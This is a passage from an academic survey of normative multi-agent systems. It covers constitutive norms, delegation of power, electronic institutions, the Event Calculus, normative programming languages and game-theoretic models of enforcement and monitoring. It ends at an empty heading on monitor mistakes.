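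The model with six clauses avoids this problem in a different way. Clause 1 chains only goals distributed to the same agent, and here delivery is distributed to the seller and payment to the customer. The model is less reliable when one agent has both duties, as in an example from the philosopher John Broome that Sun and van der Torre repeat. You ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. From these norms, CT derives that you ought to eat heartily. The model drops this conclusion only once the facts include that you do not exercise, because a consistency check then removes the duty to exercise from the calculation. CT is safer for constitutive norms because nobody can violate them. If a logged transfer counts as use, the use has in fact occurred, so the next rule can build on it.

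### From automatic sanctions to named officials

Clauses 2 and 4 are goals, not beliefs, so n can fail to recognise or punish a violation. Boella and van der Torre describe a normative system at three levels of abstraction, of which this is one, to relate their new definition to older ones.

At the most abstract level, violation and sanction follow automatically. Moving clauses 2 and 4 from the system's goals to its beliefs has this effect:

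Y ∪ {~x} → V(~x, a) ∈ out(B_n)

Y ∪ {V(~x, a)} → s ∈ out(B_n).

An agent that takes 13 units has then committed a violation even if nobody checks the log. If the pool had a rule that violators lose part of their next allowance, the agent's entitlement would already be smaller. In this notation the sanction has to be an institutional fact, like that reduced entitlement, because the system's beliefs cannot move money or lock a door. The automatic level suits a designer who only wants to know which acts the norms forbid and what sanctions violators are liable to.

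One level down, the system itself decides whether to recognise and sanction violations. This version has all six clauses, and V(~x, a) and s are decision variables of n. An agent can now consider whether an act will have consequences as well as whether it is a violation. But n is a metaphor, so it cannot actually read a log or collect a fine.

The most concrete level therefore has named agents do the work. The goals in clauses 2 and 4 pass to them through the goal distribution, the same device that gives a its task in clause 1. With b as the agent that recognises violations and c as the agent that applies sanctions, this becomes:

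Y ∪ {~x} → V(~x, a) ∈ out(GD(b))

Y ∪ {V(~x, a)} → s ∈ out(GD(c)).

The goal alone does not enable b to do anything, since V(~x, a) is now an institutional fact outside its direct control. An added clause has to supply an action z of b, such as signing a finding, that counts as the recognition:

Y ∪ {z} → V(~x, a) ∈ out(B_n).

An official violation exists if and only if b performs z, so a can do what the norm forbids without officially violating it, or comply and still be officially in violation. Neither could happen at the automatic level.

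### Delegation of power

With its goal and its action z, agent b at the most concrete level has delegated power. In general, b has delegated power to create the institutional fact p when q holds if b has an action z such that

z → p ∈ out(B_n) and q → p ∈ out(GD(b)).

Boella and van der Torre distinguish this relation from two simpler ones. In institutional empowerment, an agent's action counts as an action of the normative system, but the agent receives no goal. In delegation of goals, the agent receives a goal but no power.

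The pool's monitor has a delegated goal but no delegated power. Rule 3 requires it to report overdraws, but taking 13 units is an overdraw under the cap and the rule on transfers whether or not the monitor reports it. To delegate power to the monitor, the designer would have to make its report the act that creates an official violation. The priest who married the couple of mixed faith is in the opposite position, because he had the power to marry them but the church had no goal that he do so.

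Boella and van der Torre use delegation of power to explain what the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi calls mutual empowerment. The normative system empowers its officials, because their acts have institutional effects only under its rules. The officials also empower the system, because without their acts no violation would be recognised and no sanction applied.

### The catalytic car

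Delegation of power also applies beyond violations. In one example, a car with a catalytic converter, which cleans its exhaust, counts as ecological only once the authorities have given it an official stamp. The converter gives them a reason to grant that status. The obvious constitutive norm, that a catalytic car counts as an ecological one, omits the authorities' role.

Here the converter is a brute fact, ecological status is an institutional fact, and stamping is an action of an office b. Two rules describe the arrangement:

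stamp → ecological ∈ out(B_n)

catalytic → ecological ∈ out(GD(b)).

The second line still contains the obvious norm, but as a goal the office is supposed to achieve and no longer as a belief of the system. The table covers the four possible cases.

| Converter | Stamp | Counts as ecological? | Position of the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It has achieved its goal |
| Yes | No | No | It has not achieved its goal |
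| No | Yes | Yes | It has granted a status that its goal did not call for |
| No | No | No | It had nothing to do |

To see what this means for a driver, suppose that a town bans cars from its centre but exempts ecological ones. With a as the driver, the ban is the obligation O_an(¬enter, fine | ⊤). The exemption is a permission, which Boella and van der Torre define as a goal of the system not to treat the act as a violation:

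{ecological, enter} → ¬V(enter, a) ∈ out(G_n).

The town gives the exemption priority over the ban. The driver enters the centre in a catalytic car without a stamp. The brute facts are *catalytic* and *enter*, and the system's beliefs derive nothing further from them, because only a stamp leads to *ecological*. The ban therefore applies instead of the exemption, and its second clause gives the system the goal of recognising a violation. The driver is liable to a fine, even though the car may be as clean as an exempt one.

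If a car has a stamp, the beliefs imply that it is ecological, so the exemption applies and the driver has done nothing wrong. This holds even if a clerk has stamped a car that has no converter, because the calculation depends only on the stamp. The driver of such a car may lawfully enter the centre until somebody withdraws the car's ecological status.

If asked which cars are ecological, people would cite the norm that catalytic cars are. This norm can fail because its application depends on an office that can be slow, careless or dishonest. One might object that this is not really a constitutive norm failing, since nobody can violate a constitutive norm. The objection holds only for the rule that gives a stamped car its status, which works every time, even when the clerk is corrupt. A designer who models the norm about catalytic cars as a belief of the system will make every catalytic car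 ecological, and will be unable to represent the driver's problem.

Some constitutive norms don't need an official. In the society with the fences, putting up the fence is enough, and a checkmate ends a game of chess whether or not a referee is watching. Boella and van der Torre claim only that in many cases agents acting for the normative system bring about an institutional fact. The designer has to find out which cases these are, and this matters most where the official could gain from a wrong decision.

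### What the goal leaves out

The office has the goal of granting the status to catalytic cars, but the two rules don't penalise it for neglecting that goal. It has only the responsibility from clause 1, and no agent has the goal of recognising or sanctioning its neglect. The office therefore has no obligation, as the model defines it, to stamp the driver's car.

A designer can add the norm O_bn(stamp, s′ | catalytic), where s′ is a sanction on the office. This norm is procedural in the institutional sense because it binds an official and serves the classification of cars. Someone then has to watch the office as well, which begins a regress of enforcers. Boella and van der Torre (2003), in *Norm governed multiagent systems*, had already modelled the normative system as several agents instead of the usual single authority. The later work on delegation of power relies on that paper for the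 obligations of agents that prosecute and sanction.

The two rules also do not distinguish an honest mistake from abuse. The office's goal is conditional on the car being catalytic, not on the clerk believing that it is. A clerk deceived by a dummy converter and a clerk who took a bribe both stamp a car without a converter. To tell them apart, the designer would have to refer to the clerk's beliefs and desires. Every agent in the model has these, but the definition of delegation of power does not mention them.

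Norms that are procedural in the decision sense get no special treatment either. The office's goal determines the right outcome. A requirement to let the owner reply before the office refuses a stamp doesn't change what that outcome is. The designer can write this requirement only as one more obligation of b, so the notation would not show that it governs how b decides.

### Rival accounts of "counts as"

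These definitions are usually compared with the logic that Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published in 1996. They take "A counts as B in institution s", written A ⇒_s B, to mean that A is a sufficient condition for the institution to create B. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* (Sileno, 2015) uses a wedding to show why the arrow cannot be an ordinary conditional. A declaration of marriage makes a couple married, and "married" implies "married or Nixon is impeached". If the arrow allowed its output to be weakened, as an ordinary conditional does, the declaration would also count as creating that odd alternative.

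Jones and Sergot therefore reject WO, and they also reject SI. Boella and van der Torre, in *A Logical Architecture of a Normative System*, restate the three principles Jones and Sergot keep. If A counts as B and also as C, it counts as both together. If A counts as C and B counts as C, then "A or B" counts as C. If A counts as B and B counts as C, then A counts as C. Other logicians have criticised the last principle, though Jones and Sergot could find no counterexample. The simplified logic with goals and beliefs avoids the wedding problem more simply, because each result is a single elementary fact and "married or Nixon is impeached" is not one.

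Jones and Sergot also have an operator D_s, for what institution s recognises, and a principle that connects it to the arrow:

(A ⇒_s B) ⊃ D_s(A ⊃ B).

If A counts as B in s, then s recognises that B holds if A does. This causes trouble in an auction, where raising a hand may count as a bid, but not if the person raises it to scratch his head. Jones and Sergot reject SI, so their rules for the arrow do not imply that raising a hand and scratching one's head counts as a bid. But under the operator, the institution still recognises "if he raises his hand and scratches his head, he bids", because it recognises "if he raises his hand, he bids" and everything that follows from what it recognises.

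Boella and van der Torre prove a more general result for a fragment of this logic. Once the principle is in place, one can compute everything the institution recognises by treating the counts-as rules as ordinary conditionals, so the careful rules for the arrow make no difference to the outcome. This is a serious weakness in law, where exceptions are common. In the model with goals and beliefs, a designer can instead add a higher-priority belief that a raised hand with a scratched head is not a bid.

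In the car example, Jones and Sergot's arrow can express the office's power as stamp ⇒_s ecological. It cannot express the goal, so the description would fit an office that never stamped anything just as well as one that stamped diligently.

Grossi and colleagues treat counts-as mainly as classification, so "X counts as Y in C" means that, within context C, whatever is an X is also a Y. This suits definitions, such as an institution's definition of personal data. It also makes identity ("X counts as X") harmless, since every X is trivially an X. The account fits the car less well, because when X depends on an official's action, the description of X has to include the stamp, and the classification omits the reason for giving it.

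Sileno, Boer and van Engers object more broadly that most of the literature concentrates on classification, although an agent can also use a constitutive rule to create, modify or destroy an institutional fact. They argue that neither logical conditionals nor causal connectives fully capture the structure of constitutive rules. They propose supervenience instead, a relation in which institutional facts cannot differ unless some underlying fact differs too, and they model it with an extension of Petri nets, which are diagrams of how events change conditions. The rule stamp → ecological partly supports their objection. It covers how a car gets its status, but if the office revokes the status while the stamp remains on the car, the designer has to add another rule to remove the status.

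## How do working frameworks represent decision procedures?

A logic can describe an office that ought to stamp every catalytic car but sometimes fails to, and a programmer who implements that office must decide whether the software allows the failure. Electronic institutions don't allow it, because they turn the procedure into a protocol from which participants can't deviate. Norm-governed systems written in the Event Calculus let officials break the procedure, and separately record what each official can do, may do and must do. The normative programming language of Mehdi Dastani and colleagues lets the programmer decide whether each norm can be violated, and applies sanctions to violations automatically.

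### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution is software that stands between agents and passes on only the messages its rules allow. The idea goes back to Pablo Noriega's 1997 thesis, which took a fish market as its model. Designers draw the institution in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI runs it. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) explain the design with a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers name prices.

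Agents meet in scenes, which are conversations with a fixed protocol. The protocol is a graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation and whose arcs are labelled with the kinds of message or the time-outs that move it to the next state. An arc can also have a constraint that depends on what the agents have already said. For example, once all the bids and offers of a round are in, a buyer can accept only the lowest offer. A larger graph, the performative structure, links the scenes and determines which roles can move between them. In the auction, a trade manager matches traders in a meeting room, and they then enter a trading room as buyers or sellers.

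Every participant communicates only with its own governor, an agent that belongs to AMELI. When a buyer sends a message, the governor forwards it to the scene manager, which checks it against the arcs leading out of the current state. If the message fits an arc and satisfies the arc's constraints, the scene manager moves the scene to the new state and passes the message to the governors of the addressees. Otherwise the scene manager rejects the message, and the buyer's governor reports a failure. In a sample run, a buyer named BIGWire submits a demand for 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejects it.

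A committee vote would fit this design well. The designer would draw states for proposing, voting and declaring the result, and allow the message "carried" only if the ayes outnumber the nays. A chair who tried to declare the wrong result would get a failure message, as BIGWire did. The procedural norm would exist only in the structure of the graph, and no rule in the system would state that the chair ought to follow it.

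AMELI does represent some norms explicitly, namely obligations that arise from earlier messages. Leaving out the names of the scenes, the duty to pay for an accepted offer has the form

done(accept) ∧ ¬done(pay) → obl(pay).

The governor splits this norm into two rules. One adds the payment to the buyer's list of pending obligations when the buyer accepts an offer, and the other removes it when the buyer pays. The buyer can ask its governor for the list at any time.

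Agents in ISLANDER and AMELI cannot violate the protocol, but they can apparently fail to meet their obligations, since blocking actions cannot make a buyer pay. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues' claim in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* that agents can never violate norms in these frameworks therefore seems too strong. Of the fourteen operations that Esteva and colleagues specify for such a system, one adds obligations and one removes them, but none records a missed obligation. If a buyer never pays, the debt stays on its list. The designer could make payment the only way out of a scene, but a buyer who didn't pay would then be stuck there, and the seller would still not get the money.

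Noriega, Chopra and colleagues point out in *Regulated MAS* that designers can regiment only what the system itself controls, which limits the procedures they can build in. A bank's software can prevent an overdraft, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than she has. An electronic institution can check a declaration against the vote count but can't check whether somebody bribed the voters.

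De Vos uses "procedural norm" to mean a protocol, which suits this design. The protocol is a sequence of actions that typically ensures compliance with a higher-level norm if the agents follow it. She sees the technical challenge as proving that the two levels are consistent. One of her example norms is that a front-office trader should not carry out settlements. An institution can implement this by making the two roles incompatible, so that no agent can ever hold both. But if one firm enters two agents, one in each role, every step satisfies the protocol even though the firm is settling its own trades. AMELI could not detect this, because it checks messages and movements against the protocol and has no separate statement of the protocol's purpose.

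### Power, permission and obligation in the Event Calculus

In *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, Artikis and Pitt assume that agents may fail to comply "by accident, necessity, or design". Their approach, developed with Marek Sergot, separates three meanings of "can". An agent has physical capability if it is able to send a message, institutional power if the message creates or changes an institutional fact, and permission if the rules allow it to send the message. The priest who married the couple of mixed faith had physical capability and institutional power but not permission.

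They write their rules in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a list of events. A fluent is a proposition whose value changes over time, such as "the ballot is open". The central rule is

F holdsAt T ← E happensAt T′ ∧ T′ < T ∧ E initiates F at T′ ∧ not (F brokenBetween T′ and T).

A fluent F holds at time T if an earlier event started it and nothing has ended it since. Powers, permissions and obligations are fluents too. The rules translate directly into a Prolog program that, given a log of messages, can list each agent's powers, permissions and obligations at any point.

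The main example is a committee that votes under a simplified version of *Robert's Rules of Order*. The chair also serves as the returning officer, who declares the result. Agents P and S can propose motions and vote, while agent V can only vote.

The chair opens a session at time 1. P proposes a motion at time 2, and S seconds it at time 3. V doesn't have the role of proposer.

**Opening the ballot.** The chair has the power to open a ballot only on a seconded motion:

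pow(C, open_ballot(C, M)) holdsAt T ← status(M) = seconded holdsAt T ∧ role_of(C, chair) holdsAt T.

The chair opens the ballot at time 4. This sets the tally to 0 for and 0 against, marks every voter as not having voted, and gives the voters the power to vote.

**Voting.** A vote is valid if the ballot is open and the sender is a voter, is not the chair, and has not yet voted. Artikis and Pitt insist on distinguishing casting a vote from signalling it, for instance by sending a message over a network. If a voter who had already voted sent another message, it would arrive like the first but would not count as a vote. In their sample run, P votes for the motion at time 5, and S and V vote against it at times 6 and 7, so the motion trails by 1 to 2. S revokes its vote at time 8, which allows it to vote again, and votes for the motion at time 9. The motion then leads by 2 to 1.

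**Closing the ballot.** The chair has the power to close an open ballot at any time, but has permission to do so only when more than ten units of time have passed since it opened. This restriction protects the voters, because nobody should stop them from using their power to vote. A chair who closes the ballot early still ends the voting, but becomes liable to a sanction. In the sample run, the chair closes the ballot at time 10, only six units after opening it, and the output shows no sanction. The run therefore seems to use a different condition from the printed rule.

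**Declaring the result.** Let F be the number of votes for the motion and A the number against. The chair's obligation is

obl(C, declare(C, M, carried)) holdsAt T ← role_of(C, chair) holdsAt T ∧ status(M) = voted holdsAt T ∧ votes(M) = (F, A) holdsAt T ∧ F > A.

When the tally is 2 to 1, the chair is obliged to declare the motion carried. The output also lists a permission to declare it carried, but the power it lists is only to declare, without specifying a result.

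### When the returning officer declares the wrong result

At time 11 in the sample run, the chair declares the motion not carried. The declaration takes effect because the chair has the power to declare a result. The vote ends, P and S can propose motions again, and the committee has formally rejected a motion that most voters supported.

The program also enters a sanction against the chair, with the code 102. The printed rules give the same code to closing a ballot early, so the code alone doesn't identify the offence. The entry leads to a penalty only if somebody objects, because *Robert's Rules* allows any action that nobody objects to. No action in the printed list reverses a declaration, so P's simplest remedy is to propose the motion again.

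The program has to separate power from permission to represent this situation. If the designer gave the chair the power to declare only the true result, the false declaration would have no effect and the motion would still have no result. The program could not then represent a committee that has made a wrong decision. If the designer instead treated everything within the chair's power as permitted, the false result would stand, but the chair would have done nothing wrong, so nobody would have grounds for an objection.

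Conversely, if P announced at time 11 that the motion was carried, the announcement would be true but have no institutional effect, because P is not the chair. To determine whether the motion passed, an agent therefore has to check who declared the result as well as the vote count.

The chair's duty to declare the true result is procedural only in the institutional sense, like a judge's duty to convict. The rule on how long the ballot must stay open is also procedural in the decision sense, because it favours neither result.

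Artikis and Pitt apply the same distinctions to a shared resource, such as a file that only one agent can use at a time. They write this example in C+, another logic of actions and their effects. A chair has the power to assign the free resource to any agent that has requested it, but permission to assign it only to the best candidate. One penalty for choosing another agent is that the chair temporarily loses the power to assign. This is stricter than a mark on the record, since the chair's next assignment would be void. However, if there is only one chair, the resource stands idle until the power returns, which also penalises the agents waiting for it.

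### Counts-as rules and sanction rules

Dastani and colleagues designed a programming language for norms, which they illustrate with a railway station. A program lists the agents, the initial brute facts, the effects of each action, the counts-as rules and the sanction rules. The norms of the station are

{at_platform, −ticket} ⇒ {viol1}

{in_train, −ticket} ⇒ {viol⊥}

{viol1} ⇒ {fined10}.

The first rule makes standing on the platform without a ticket count as a violation. The second marks being on the train without a ticket with the special symbol viol⊥, which denotes a state the system must never enter. The third is a sanction rule, which imposes a fine of 10 euros for the violation. Sanction rules work in the opposite direction from counts-as rules, leading from institutional facts back to brute ones.

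For each action, the program updates the brute facts and applies the counts-as rules until they yield nothing new. If the result contains viol⊥, the action cannot take place. Otherwise, the program applies the sanction rules and adds their results to the brute facts.

Suppose a passenger enters the platform without a ticket. The program derives viol1 and fines her. She then tries to board the train, but this would produce viol⊥, so she stays on the platform. She buys a ticket and boards. The program recomputes the violations after every action, so viol1 disappears once she has the ticket, but the fine remains because it is a brute fact. Lingering on the platform does not increase her fine, since adding fined10 to a set that already contains it changes nothing. A program for the computing pool would need to include the round in each fine, or an agent could overdraw in every round and be fined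 only once.

No official takes part in this process. Dastani and colleagues acknowledge that police officers and similar agents usually issue sanctions in human systems, whereas in their framework the sanction necessarily follows the violation, as with an automatic speed camera. This is the automatic level of the three that Boella and van der Torre describe.

An official can still appear in the program as one of the agents. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the language with variables, so that a rule can apply to any agent X. With this version, a designer could write the false declaration as

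chair(X), declared_lost(X) ⇒ rejected

chair(X), declared_lost(X), ayes_ahead ⇒ viol_declaration(X)

viol_declaration(X) ⇒ suspended(X).

The first of these invented rules expresses the chair's power, since only the chair's declaration counts as a rejection of the motion. The second expresses the lack of permission. The language can therefore distinguish power from permission, but it has no special notation for either, so readers have to infer which is which from the rules. The language also has no arithmetic, so the environment has to supply "ayes ahead" as a fact. A duty to declare promptly would be harder to write because it requires a deadline.

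Aştefănoaei and colleagues also examine whether the language guarantees regimentation and enforcement. They count a norm as enforced only if every violation eventually leads to its sanction. The basic version of the language guarantees regimentation, because the program checks each action before the action takes effect. It does not guarantee enforcement, because a sanction can itself trigger a counts-as rule. Suppose a fine leaves the passenger's account overdrawn, and an overdrawn account counts as another violation. The program has already applied the counts-as rules for this step, so it will not detect the new violation until some agent acts again, which may never happen.

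The timing of the checks is also a design choice. Aştefănoaei and colleagues call a society "autocratic" if the program inspects the norms after every action, and "most liberal" if monitoring runs as a separate process, independent of the agents. In the "most liberal" society, the designer has to add an assumption that the monitor runs often enough, since otherwise an agent could violate norms forever without being checked.

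### The three designs compared

| | ISLANDER/AMELI | Event Calculus | Normative programming language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where substantive norms sit | In constraints on messages and in rules that create obligations | In rules for permission and obligation | In counts-as rules that define violations |
| Where procedural norms sit | In the graphs of scenes and of movement between them | In rules for the power, permission and obligation of each role | In no special place. The programmer can write them as further counts-as and sanction rules |
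| Can an official break a procedure? | No, but it can stay silent | Yes, and the act can still be valid | Yes, if the official is one of the agents and the norm is not regimented |
| What is lost when a procedure is built in as a protocol | Useful departures that the designer did not foresee | The difference between a void act and a valid but wrongful one | The violation itself, and with it any ground for a sanction |

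The losses in the last row matter most when the protocol is wrong. Suppose every committee member has voted after three units of time, but the rules require the ballot to stay open for more than ten. Under the Event Calculus rules, the chair could close the ballot early, and probably nobody would object. In an electronic institution, everyone would have to wait unless the designer had added an arc for this case.

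On the other hand, a built-in protocol spares the agents the work of watching the chair and objecting. It is the better choice for a sealed vote count, where no participant could tell that the chair had declared the wrong result, because the Event Calculus version depends on an agent noticing the false declaration and objecting to it.

Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, classify frameworks by what their norms regulate. ISLANDER and InstAL, a language that derives institutional facts from events, have norms on actions. OPERA and MOISE+, which model organisations, have norms on the states that agents should bring about. They knew of no system that could specify both kinds of norm. This makes it hard to state a procedure alongside its purpose, because a procedure consists of actions and its purpose is often a state, such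 as a correct record of the committee's decisions.

Published accounts disagree about whether S-MOISE+, software that runs organisations specified in MOISE+, allows agents to violate norms. Dastani and colleagues write that agents can violate norms but that the system has no built-in response. Alechina and colleagues, who include Dastani, write that agents cannot violate norms at all. A designer who needs violations to be either possible or impossible would do well to test the software first.

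### How an agent weighs norms against its own goals

All three designs observe only the agents' actions, so they don't explain why the chair decides to declare the wrong result. Some researchers have therefore built norms into the agent's own reasoning.

The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues introduced in 2001, takes its name from beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The agent has a set of conditional rules for each of these. It starts from what it observes and applies the rules in order of priority, skipping any rule whose result would contradict what it has already derived. The order determines the agent's character. A social agent applies its obligation rules before its desire rules, and a selfish agent does the reverse.

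Suppose the chair of the committee believes that the ayes are ahead and is obliged to declare the motion carried, but wants to declare it lost. A social chair applies the obligation first and derives that it will declare the motion carried. The desire contradicts this result, so the chair skips the desire. A selfish chair applies the desire first and skips the obligation. Both chairs apply their beliefs before either, because an agent that let its desires override its beliefs would conclude that the nays had won, which would be wishful thinking rather than a decision to break a norm.

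A fixed order is easy to understand but rather crude. A selfish chair would declare the wrong result whether the penalty was a reprimand or permanent exclusion, unless its designer added a rule about penalties. The programming language N-2APL, which Alechina and colleagues describe in their survey, lets an agent consider its goals, norms, sanctions and deadlines together before it selects its plans. The agent violates a norm and accepts the sanction if this is in its overall interest, for instance if complying would prevent it from achieving an important goal. It commits to plans that meet its most important goals and obligations on time and respect its most important prohibitions.

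This makes the agent's behaviour depend on how important its designer considers each goal and norm. An institution that admits agents from many owners has no access to those rankings, so it cannot rely on its officials to be social in the BOID sense. AMELI at least helps agents that want to comply by reporting which obligations are pending.

### Frameworks for agents built on language models

Agents in the older designs don't have to reason with explicit rules. A participant in AMELI only has to be able to open a communication channel and send correctly formatted messages, so a program built on a language model could take part. Recent frameworks for such programs mostly represent less of a procedure than the older designs do.

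Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in 2025, standardises how agents from different makers describe their skills and exchange messages about a task. The task moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", which resemble the states of a scene in an electronic institution. But the protocol does not define the agents' obligations to each other, so an agent that accepts a task and then abandons it has broken no norm that the protocol represents.

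Like the railway station, NormGym, the grid world with hidden rules, has a substantive norm and an automatic sanction. No agent is assigned to detect violations, so the test has no role for a procedural norm in the institutional sense.

AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun presented in 2025, comes closer. It is a small language for rules that restrict a language-model agent while it runs. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response if they hold. The response can be to stop the agent or to have the user inspect the action first, for example before a transfer of money. A rule that requires inspection is an explicit procedural norm in the decision sense, because it prescribes a step on the way to a decision and leaves the result to the user.

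The software regiments this step, so the agent can't skip it. But the software doesn't make the user read a transfer before approving it, and a user who approves every transfer unread has technically completed the inspection. To treat this as a failure, a designer would have to add a norm addressed to the user and a way to tell careful approvals from careless ones.

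## Who enforces the norms, and why would they?

If a designer adds a norm that users must read a transfer before approving it, someone has to check whether they do and respond if they don't. The same is true of every norm that the software does not regiment. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre ask the general question of how to make agents in a system comply with a set of norms, and they treat each solution as a change to the game that the agents play.

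### How implementing a norm changes the game

Grossi and colleagues separate this problem from the choice of norms, so that a designer whose method fails can replace the method and keep the norm. In *Enforceable Social Laws*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) had already distinguished choosing laws for a society of agents from choosing a system to control it, and found that choosing the control system raises its own computational problems. Grossi and colleagues concede that the separation has limits, because a norm that nobody can implement may undermine agents' faith in the other norms.

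Their running example is a robotic arm that stacks blocks. A norm forbids it to move a block that has another block on top. They write such norms in the form

pre → [a]viol,

which means that doing action a when pre holds always leads to a violation. The game is a tree whose branches are actions and whose end points have payoffs. Before the designer intervenes, the arm earns 1 by breaking the norm and 0 by following it, so it breaks the norm.

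Regimentation removes the forbidden branch. Perfect enforcement, as Grossi and colleagues call it, keeps every branch but changes the payoffs so that some lawful outcome has a higher payoff than any violation. In the example, the arm can still break the norm, but its payoff is now 0 for violating and 1 for complying.

They also introduce a "retarded precondition", which the system checks only after the agent has acted. If the result is a violation, the system undoes the action. Suppose a norm forbids throwing a six. Regimentation would have to forbid throwing the die entirely, whereas a retarded precondition allows the throw and cancels it if a six comes up. The method is less useful in the computing pool because nobody can return units to a round that is over. The pool could withhold the results of an oversized job, but the other nine agents would still have lost the computing time.

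Someone usually has to apply sanctions, so Grossi and colleagues add a second player, the enforcer, who rewards or punishes the arm after each outcome. Two new norms forbid the enforcer from rewarding violations or punishing compliance. Each cell in the table lists the arm's payoff first and the enforcer's second.

| | Enforcer follows its norms | Enforcer breaks its norms |
|---|---|---|
| Arm complies | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
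| Arm violates | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The enforcer gets a higher payoff by following its norms, whatever the arm does, and when it follows them, the arm gets a higher payoff by complying. These choices form the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. But Grossi and colleagues get this result by giving the enforcer a payoff of 1 for doing its job, and a designer would have to find a source for that reward. They also assume perfect information, so the enforcer knows about every violation without having to look for it.

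### What monitors see, miss and cost

*Monitoring norms*, by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, uses the term "norm monitoring" for checking whether an individual complies with the norms. A monitor needs a record of what the agent did and norms stated in a form it can apply to that record. For the computing pool, these are a log of who drew each unit and the cap in force in that round. The verdict can be compliance, violation or "inconclusive". For example, the verdict on a duty with a deadline is inconclusive until the agent performs the duty or the deadline passes.

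A monitor is partial if it cannot tell some courses of events apart. Suppose the log recorded only the combined use of each pair of agents. A total of 20 units could then mean 10 each, which is allowed, or 13 and 7, which is not. The designer can make the log more detailed or, as Dastani and colleagues suggest, weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every violation of it. The monitor could detect every violation of a cap of 20 units per pair, but that cap would permit the split of 13 and 7 that the original cap was meant to prevent.

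No monitor can check norms about things that nobody can observe, such as an agent's private reasons. Compliance with other norms is observable in principle but takes too much computation to check. For example, verifying that an agent used the cheapest possible schedule for a hundred jobs could take longer than running the jobs.

Prohibitions pose a further problem because the monitor has to establish that something did not happen. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) assumes that an action the system has not recorded has not occurred. A monitor needs some such assumption to confirm that an agent has not overdrawn, but this one also means that any violation missing from the log is treated as compliance.

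Dastani and colleagues note that the agent that violates a norm may not be the guilty party, so even an accurate finding of a violation doesn't establish who is to blame. If one agent submitted a job under another's name, the log would record an overdraw by the victim.

Monitoring also uses resources. If a single central monitor fails, the whole system goes unwatched, and the sensitive records it collects make it a target. Several monitors can share the work, but they need bandwidth and coordination, and they detect some violations late because they have to exchange information first. Checking everything may be infeasible in very large systems, in which case the designer has to set sanctions according to the probability of detection. Dastani and colleagues found that most architectures for normative systems treat the monitor as an abstract facility that their builders seldom implement.

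### Why would a monitor look?

Checks use computing that could go to other work, so a monitor that must supply that computing itself has a reason to skip them. The following inspection game uses invented numbers to illustrate how this affects the agents' compliance.

One agent chooses whether to overdraw and one monitor chooses whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. The agent gains 4 by overdrawing. If the monitor inspects, the agent keeps the 4 but pays a fine of 10. The monitor loses 1 by inspecting and gains 5 if it catches the agent overdrawing. The agent's payoff again comes first.

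| | Monitor inspects | Monitor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent overdraws | −6, 4 | 4, 0 |
| Agent complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the monitor always inspected, the agent would comply, and the monitor would then save money by not inspecting. But if it never inspected, the agent would overdraw, which would make inspection worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that both players choose at random with certain probabilities.

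Let p be the probability of inspection and q the probability of an overdraw. The agent is willing to randomise only if overdrawing and complying pay the same:

4 − 10p = 0, so p = 0.4.

The monitor is willing to randomise only if inspecting pays the same as not inspecting:

5q − 1 = 0, so q = 0.2.

More generally, p is the agent's gain divided by the fine, and q is the cost of inspection divided by the reward for a catch. The fine does not appear in the formula for violations. The next table shows what happens if the designer doubles the fine or the reward.

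| | Probability of inspection | Probability of overdraw | Undetected overdraws per 100 rounds | Cost of inspections per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12 | 40 |
| Fine of 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 20 |
| Reward of 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 40 |

Doubling the fine halves the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate at 0.2. The higher fine would deter the agent if the monitor kept inspecting as often as before, but the monitor would then catch too few violators to cover its costs, so it inspects less. The higher fine therefore makes monitoring cheaper, but more overdraws go undetected.

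*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, by Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, describes a mechanism by Cardoso and Oliveira that raises fines when the number of violations exceeds a threshold. If this mechanism had to rely on the monitor in this game, it could raise the fine repeatedly without reducing violations. It may avoid this problem because it has a central entity that tracks the agents' commitments.

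Doubling the monitor's reward for each catch halves violations without increasing the average total paid in rewards. The monitor makes 8 catches per 100 rounds at the original reward of 5, but only 4 at a reward of 10. It earns 40 in both cases, which just covers the cost of inspection. A reward of 10 also equals the original fine, so the designer could let the monitor keep the fines.

These results assume that both players know all the payoffs, care only about their own expected payoff, and treat each round separately. They also assume that an inspection always reveals the truth and that the monitor has no stake in compliance beyond its reward. If overdraws also harmed the monitor, or if it could lose its post for missing them, violations would no longer depend only on the cost of inspection and the reward.

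The result also changes if the monitor can commit to an inspection rate that the agent knows and believes. The agent complies if that rate is above 0.4. Doubling the fine would then let the monitor lower the rate to just above 0.2 with no increase in violations. Software is well suited to this kind of commitment because a designer can publish a program that selects rounds to inspect at random and prevent the monitor from changing it.

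But a monitor that is paid for catching violations should not choose its own inspection rate, because it would earn the most by inspecting slightly too little to deter anyone. If it committed to a rate just above 0.4, it would catch nobody and lose about 0.4 per round. At a rate just below 0.4, the agent would overdraw every time, and the monitor would earn almost 1.6 per round. The designer should therefore fix the rate, or pay the monitor for inspecting rather than for finding violations.

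### When the monitor makes mistakes

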